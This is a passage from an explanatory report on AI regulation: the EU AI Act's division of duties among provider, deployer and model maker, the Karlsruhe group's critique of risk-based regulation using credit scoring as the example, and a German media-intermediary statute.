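The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act instead placed most duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The "user", here the clinic, had fewer duties. Jacobs and Simon prefer this approach, even though it fits the network less closely, because an organisation is always answerable and has to obtain information and cooperation from the others.

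They admit that this may prevent a provider from using a ready-made model if its maker won't disclose enough about it. They accept this for high-risk systems, which seems right from the patient's point of view. But a small software firm has little power to demand information from a large technology company, and the 2021 draft contained little about what suppliers had to share.

### The division of duties in the final AI Act

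The final AI Act of 2024 still places most duties on the provider, but it renames the user a "deployer" and adds duties for makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If the health tool counts as high-risk, as many medical devices do, and the technology company's language software is a general-purpose model, the main duties are divided as follows.

| Role | In the example | Main duties |
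|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Technology company | Document the model and inform firms that build on it about its abilities and limits |
| Provider | Software firm | Manage risks and data quality, document the system, have it assessed before sale and monitor it afterwards |
| Deployer | Clinic | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, monitor it and check the input data it controls |

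This addresses part of the Hamburg criticism. The software firm is now legally entitled to information from the model's maker, although the Act exempts the makers of most open-source models from providing it. Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article doesn't mention training data, so it is less certain that the hospitals would have to help.

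Under Article 25, the clinic becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the clinic, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A company can thus avoid this duty with a line in its terms of use, leaving the clinic with obligations it may be unable to meet.

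The parties can't settle these roles by contract alone. *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that classification always depends on the facts. Someone therefore still has to investigate who did what, which fixed roles were supposed to make unnecessary. It is particularly unclear how much a firm must alter a general-purpose model before it counts as the maker of a new one. Simon may have a say in such questions, since she joined the Commission's AI Act Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to Universität Hamburg.

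Overall, the final Act supports Jacobs and Simon's choice of a fixed provider and fills much of the information-sharing gap they found. It does less about another problem they raised, the cumulative harm from many systems. If every health insurer uses software to set individual prices, for example, solidarity between healthy and sick people may weaken even though each insurer follows the rules. No single provider causes this, so giving providers more duties is unlikely to prevent it.

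The Act also does not decide who must pay compensation when something goes wrong. That question has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a company's behalf. In September 2026, the newspaper FAZ interviewed Simon and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer research institute IKS about AI models that attack companies and private individuals. The headline, as listed on the University of Hamburg's *Ethics in IT* page, was that firms must be liable for what they delegate to AI agents. Such a rule would give victims a clear party to sue, but the firm using an agent may have little control over the model behind it.

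## Risk regulation and advice to public authorities

GOAL's Karlsruhe group studied how much risk from AI is acceptable. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) argue that measurement alone can't answer this question because the answer depends on value judgements. They acknowledge GOAL's grant in the article, which updates the group's 2022 preprint on the draft AI Act to cover the final law.

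Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties on systems that are expected to cause more harm. Regulators of chemicals can draw on research into how much of a substance makes people ill, though they still have to decide how much illness to accept. With AI, the GOAL group is mainly concerned with risks to fundamental rights such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment. People disagree about what these rights require, so regulators have no agreed scale for rating a system's risk.

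This work builds on Orwat's 2018 study for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, published in German in 2019 and English in 2020. According to ITAS, his team collected known cases of discrimination involving algorithms and analysed their causes. Such a collection can show how harm happens, but not how often. The Karlsruhe group later made the same point when it called for regular, independent surveys of where companies and authorities use AI and how many people it affects.

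### The value judgements behind a credit score

A regulator assessing the risk of a bank's credit-scoring software first has to choose what to protect. If it only cares about equal treatment, it will compare the results of different groups, but if it also cares about dignity, it has to ask whether software should judge someone by how similar people behaved in the past. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal which held, in a case about automated credit decisions, that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for assessing one person's creditworthiness.

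The regulator could also consider the common good. People who don't know what affects their score may avoid certain websites or services to be safe. This does little harm to any single customer, but society is harmed if whole groups withdraw from services where people meet and discuss politics.

The next task is to define harm. On one view of data protection, people should control their data, so the harm is using it without their permission. On another view, which the article traces to Germany's Constitutional Court, people should be able to develop their personality without worrying about who is recording them. A credit score can then cause harm even if the customer has agreed to it. Technical measures of privacy mostly test how well a system hides people's identities. A credit bureau has to know whose score it is calculating, so these measures would miss most of this harm.

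The regulator then has to weigh harms of different kinds. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 loan applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would default. With a strict pass mark, the software refuses 80 of those who would default and 180 of those who would repay. With a looser one, it refuses 50 who would default and 45 who would repay. The strict pass mark therefore prevents 30 more defaults but turns away 135 more people who would have repaid. A statistician can calculate these numbers but can't determine from them alone whether preventing the extra defaults justifies the extra refusals.

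The answer also differs between fields. As the article points out, doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. Choosing one fairness measure for every use of AI would therefore impose one idea of justice on every field.

The Karlsruhe group is right that a number can hide a political choice, but measurement can also make such a choice visible. Without the figures above, nobody would know that the strict pass mark denied 135 reliable people a loan. A bank that went back to human loan officers would still accept some rate of error, probably without knowing what it was. The article calls on researchers and the public to work out which rights can sensibly be measured, and it treats dignity as one that can't.

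### Who decides what is acceptable

Courts and parliaments normally decide when one right may give way to another. A court asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would achieve it, and whether the restriction is proportionate. Orwat and colleagues object that the AI Act leaves much of this weighing to private organisations. Providers of high-risk systems must judge which remaining risks are acceptable, and most of them assess their own compliance. Unlike a court, a bank or software firm making that judgement will weigh other people's rights against its own profits.

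Standards bodies also have a large role. If a provider follows the European standards written for the Act, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Engineers and company representatives do much of the work in these bodies, while groups representing the people affected often lack the money to take part. The article adds that standards bodies have little experience of interpreting fundamental rights. They may therefore standardise procedures, such as how to document a risk, without specifying how much risk is acceptable, which would leave that decision to the provider.

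Even when a system's use is on the official high-risk list, its provider can decide that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Orwat and colleagues think this gives providers considerable leeway. The exemption matters less for credit scoring, because the Act does not allow it for systems that profile people.

The group wants democratic processes to settle the main questions, with the people affected taking part. It prefers legislation to court rulings because rulings take years, depend on someone suing and may not apply to other situations. This is a reasonable aim, but the group says little in the article about how it would work. Elected politicians passed the AI Act, including the parts that delegate decisions, and could hardly set an acceptable error rate for every type of software. They could at least settle the few most important questions,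 such as whether a bank may refuse a loan without a person looking at the case.

### The risk matrix and the AI Act's classes

GOAL's 2020 summer school tried out a more practical approach, the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix, which sorts uses of AI by how severe the potential harm is and how much people depend on the decision. A shop's refusal to let a customer pay by invoice would rank low on both, because the customer can pay another way. A mortgage refusal would rank much higher, especially if every bank in town used the same score. The same software can therefore rank differently depending on its use. ITM doesn't record how the participants classified their examples or how much they agreed.

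ITM also doesn't report how Schneider and Rudschies distinguished ethics from risk assessment in their talk. The Karlsruhe group suggested one answer the same month in *Risikoregulierung der KI* ("Risk regulation of AI"), a comment on the European Commission's white paper on AI (Orwat, Folberth and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that an ethical assessment looks in particular at how risks are distributed. If two scoring tools each wrongly refuse 100 people, but one spreads its mistakes across all applicants and nearly all the people the other wrongly refuses are single mothers, both could occupy the same place in the matrix. Most people would still consider the second tool worse.

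The Karlsruhe approach overlaps with the matrix approach, since the same comment suggested choosing areas for regulation partly by how much people depend on them, with work, housing and credit as examples. The two differ more on timing, because a matrix lets a developer start sorting immediately, whereas the Karlsruhe group wanted a political decision on the criteria first.

The AI Act mostly sorts systems by listing their uses.

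| Risk class | What the AI Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Certain kinds of social scoring |
| High | Requires risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other things | Credit scoring |
| Limited | Mainly requires openness about the use of AI | Chatbots |
| Minimal | Relies on voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters |

General-purpose models have their own rules, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk". One test for this is whether training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That number is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, not the model's effects on people.

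A list gives companies more certainty than a matrix. A bank knows that credit scoring is high-risk without debating how much its customers depend on it. But a list puts a score for a small phone contract in the same class as a score for a mortgage. A use missing from the list may also not be subject to the stricter duties, which is why Orwat and colleagues criticise the omission of the media sector.

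Their more basic objection is that any risk-based law accepts some rights violations in the lower risk classes in return for innovation and lower costs. The Commission had considered rules that would apply regardless of risk. According to the 2024 article, it thought these rules would help enforce existing fundamental rights laws more effectively, but rejected them because of the administrative costs and the burden on companies.

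When the EU adopted the Act, it set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies should therefore check the current text of the Act. The proposal also illustrates the Karlsruhe group's point about standards bodies, since the Commission was reluctant to enforce the duties before those bodies had specified them.

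### The Karlsruhe advice to the European Commission

The Karlsruhe comment of June 2020 was an attempt to influence the law. The Commission had invited public responses to its white paper and received more than 1,000, so submitting one didn't require special access. The comment is still useful evidence because its recommendations are public and can be compared with the final Act.

| Recommendation in 2020 | AI Act in 2024 |
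|---|---|
| Develop binding requirements for AI generally, and consider applying them below the high-risk level | Parliament proposed general principles for all AI in 2023, but they were missing from the final deal |
| Don't delegate risk assessment to testing or certification bodies before there are politically legitimate criteria | Most high-risk providers assess themselves, and private bodies assess some systems |
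| Suspend the use of AI that infers personal traits, including creditworthiness | Credit scoring is legal but high-risk |
| If some areas need priority, choose them by their importance for people's rights and not by industry | The high-risk list includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| Tell people the criteria behind a decision, not just that software made it | People affected by many high-risk decisions can demand an explanation |

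The first three recommendations failed, at least in the form the group wanted. The last two resemble parts of the Act, but many others asked for similar things, and nothing in the comment or the 2024 article shows that the Commission took the ideas from the Karlsruhe group.

The suspension was the most radical proposal. Orwat and colleagues wanted it to last until independent studies had established the effects on people's rights, a public political process had weighed the benefits against the risks, and regulators had a way to supervise systems that keep learning. For credit scoring, this could have taken years. In the meantime, banks would still have had to choose among applicants, perhaps by cruder rules or by lending only to people they already knew.

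A milder proposal would have limited software in sensitive areas to criteria with a scientifically robust causal link to what it was assessing. Missed payments might qualify as a criterion for creditworthiness, but a postcode probably wouldn't. The bank's human overseer would also have to be able to explain a decision at any time. If nobody could explain the system's decisions, the comment recommended banning it in areas essential to people's personal development.

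The group also returned to discrimination, the subject of Orwat's study, and recommended giving anti-discrimination bodies access to companies' records and letting associations sue on behalf of the people affected. This would help a rejected job applicant who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination but can't get the data to prove it.

### The opinion for the state media authorities

The state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media in Germany, approached GOAL while drafting statutes to fill in the details of the State Media Treaty. They wanted to identify likely problems in applying them. According to ITM, the Münster team's opinion focused on the legal characteristics of intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, and on their use of AI. ITM doesn't describe the team's recommendations, and the opinion doesn't seem to be publicly available.

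Besides asking Hoeren, the authorities discussed a draft with experts and interest groups over several months, according to Bitkom's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2021), a comment by the German digital industry association on the next version.

The later text is public. The media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landesanstalt für Medien Nordrhein-Westfalen) issued its version, the *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2024), on 6 September 2024. The statute was to take effect on 1 January 2025 only if all the other state media authorities had issued matching statutes by the end of 2024.

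The statute requires a search engine or social network to explain the main criteria by which it selects and ranks content, how much weight each has and what they are meant to achieve. The company must also disclose whether payments affect the ranking, how it personalises results and whether it favours its own content. Under the treaty, services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany are exempt from most of these rules.

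The ban on discrimination covers services with a particularly strong influence on which journalism people see. Such a service violates the ban if it systematically departs from its own ranking criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly make a publisher's work hard to find. Without the second condition, a company could easily avoid the ban by publishing unfair criteria and following them.

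The authority decides what is unfair by weighing the interests involved, with diversity of opinion as the goal. It can demand internal documents and question the employees who set the criteria. The statute is closer than the AI Act to what the Karlsruhe group wanted in that a public authority makes the value judgement. But the authority still has a lot of discretion, and "unfair" is no easier to measure here than in credit scoring.

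It is impossible to tell how much of this came from GOAL without knowing what the Münster team recommended. Bitkom's comment, however, can be compared with the 2024 statute. The early draft counted users separately for each function of a service. Bitkom objected, and the statute doesn't mention separate functions. Bitkom also wanted companies to prove their user numbers only when they claim the exemption for small services, and the statute includes this limit.

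Bitkom's other requests were less successful. The statute still requires the information to be in German, no more than two links away and available without logging in, although Bitkom had opposed all three requirements. Bitkom had also asked for at least six months to prepare, but the North Rhine-Westphalian statute allowed less than four. Even where the text changed as Bitkom wanted, someone else may have persuaded the authorities. For GOAL, the evidence shows only that the authorities asked for its opinion.

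### The consultation for the Dutch government

The second direct request came from the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society, which was studying AI regulation for the Dutch government with other universities. The institute included Hoeren's group in an expert consultation. According to ITM, the Münster researchers assessed current law and considered possible changes to existing standards in AI guidelines.

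ITM doesn't report which changes they favoured. It also doesn't name the ministry or the study the project produced, so its account can't be used to trace their advice into Dutch policy. In any case, the advice would have reached the government indirectly, because the Tilburg researchers and their partners had to decide what to pass on.

Linnet Taylor of the Tilburg institute, in turn, spoke at GOAL's conference in April 2021 about whether guidelines and regulation could turn fairness in AI into a formal rule. According to ITM, participants in the discussion after her talk disagreed about whether normative or "human-centred" concepts were the better way to create trustworthy AI. Orwat presented the problems of risk regulation later the same day.
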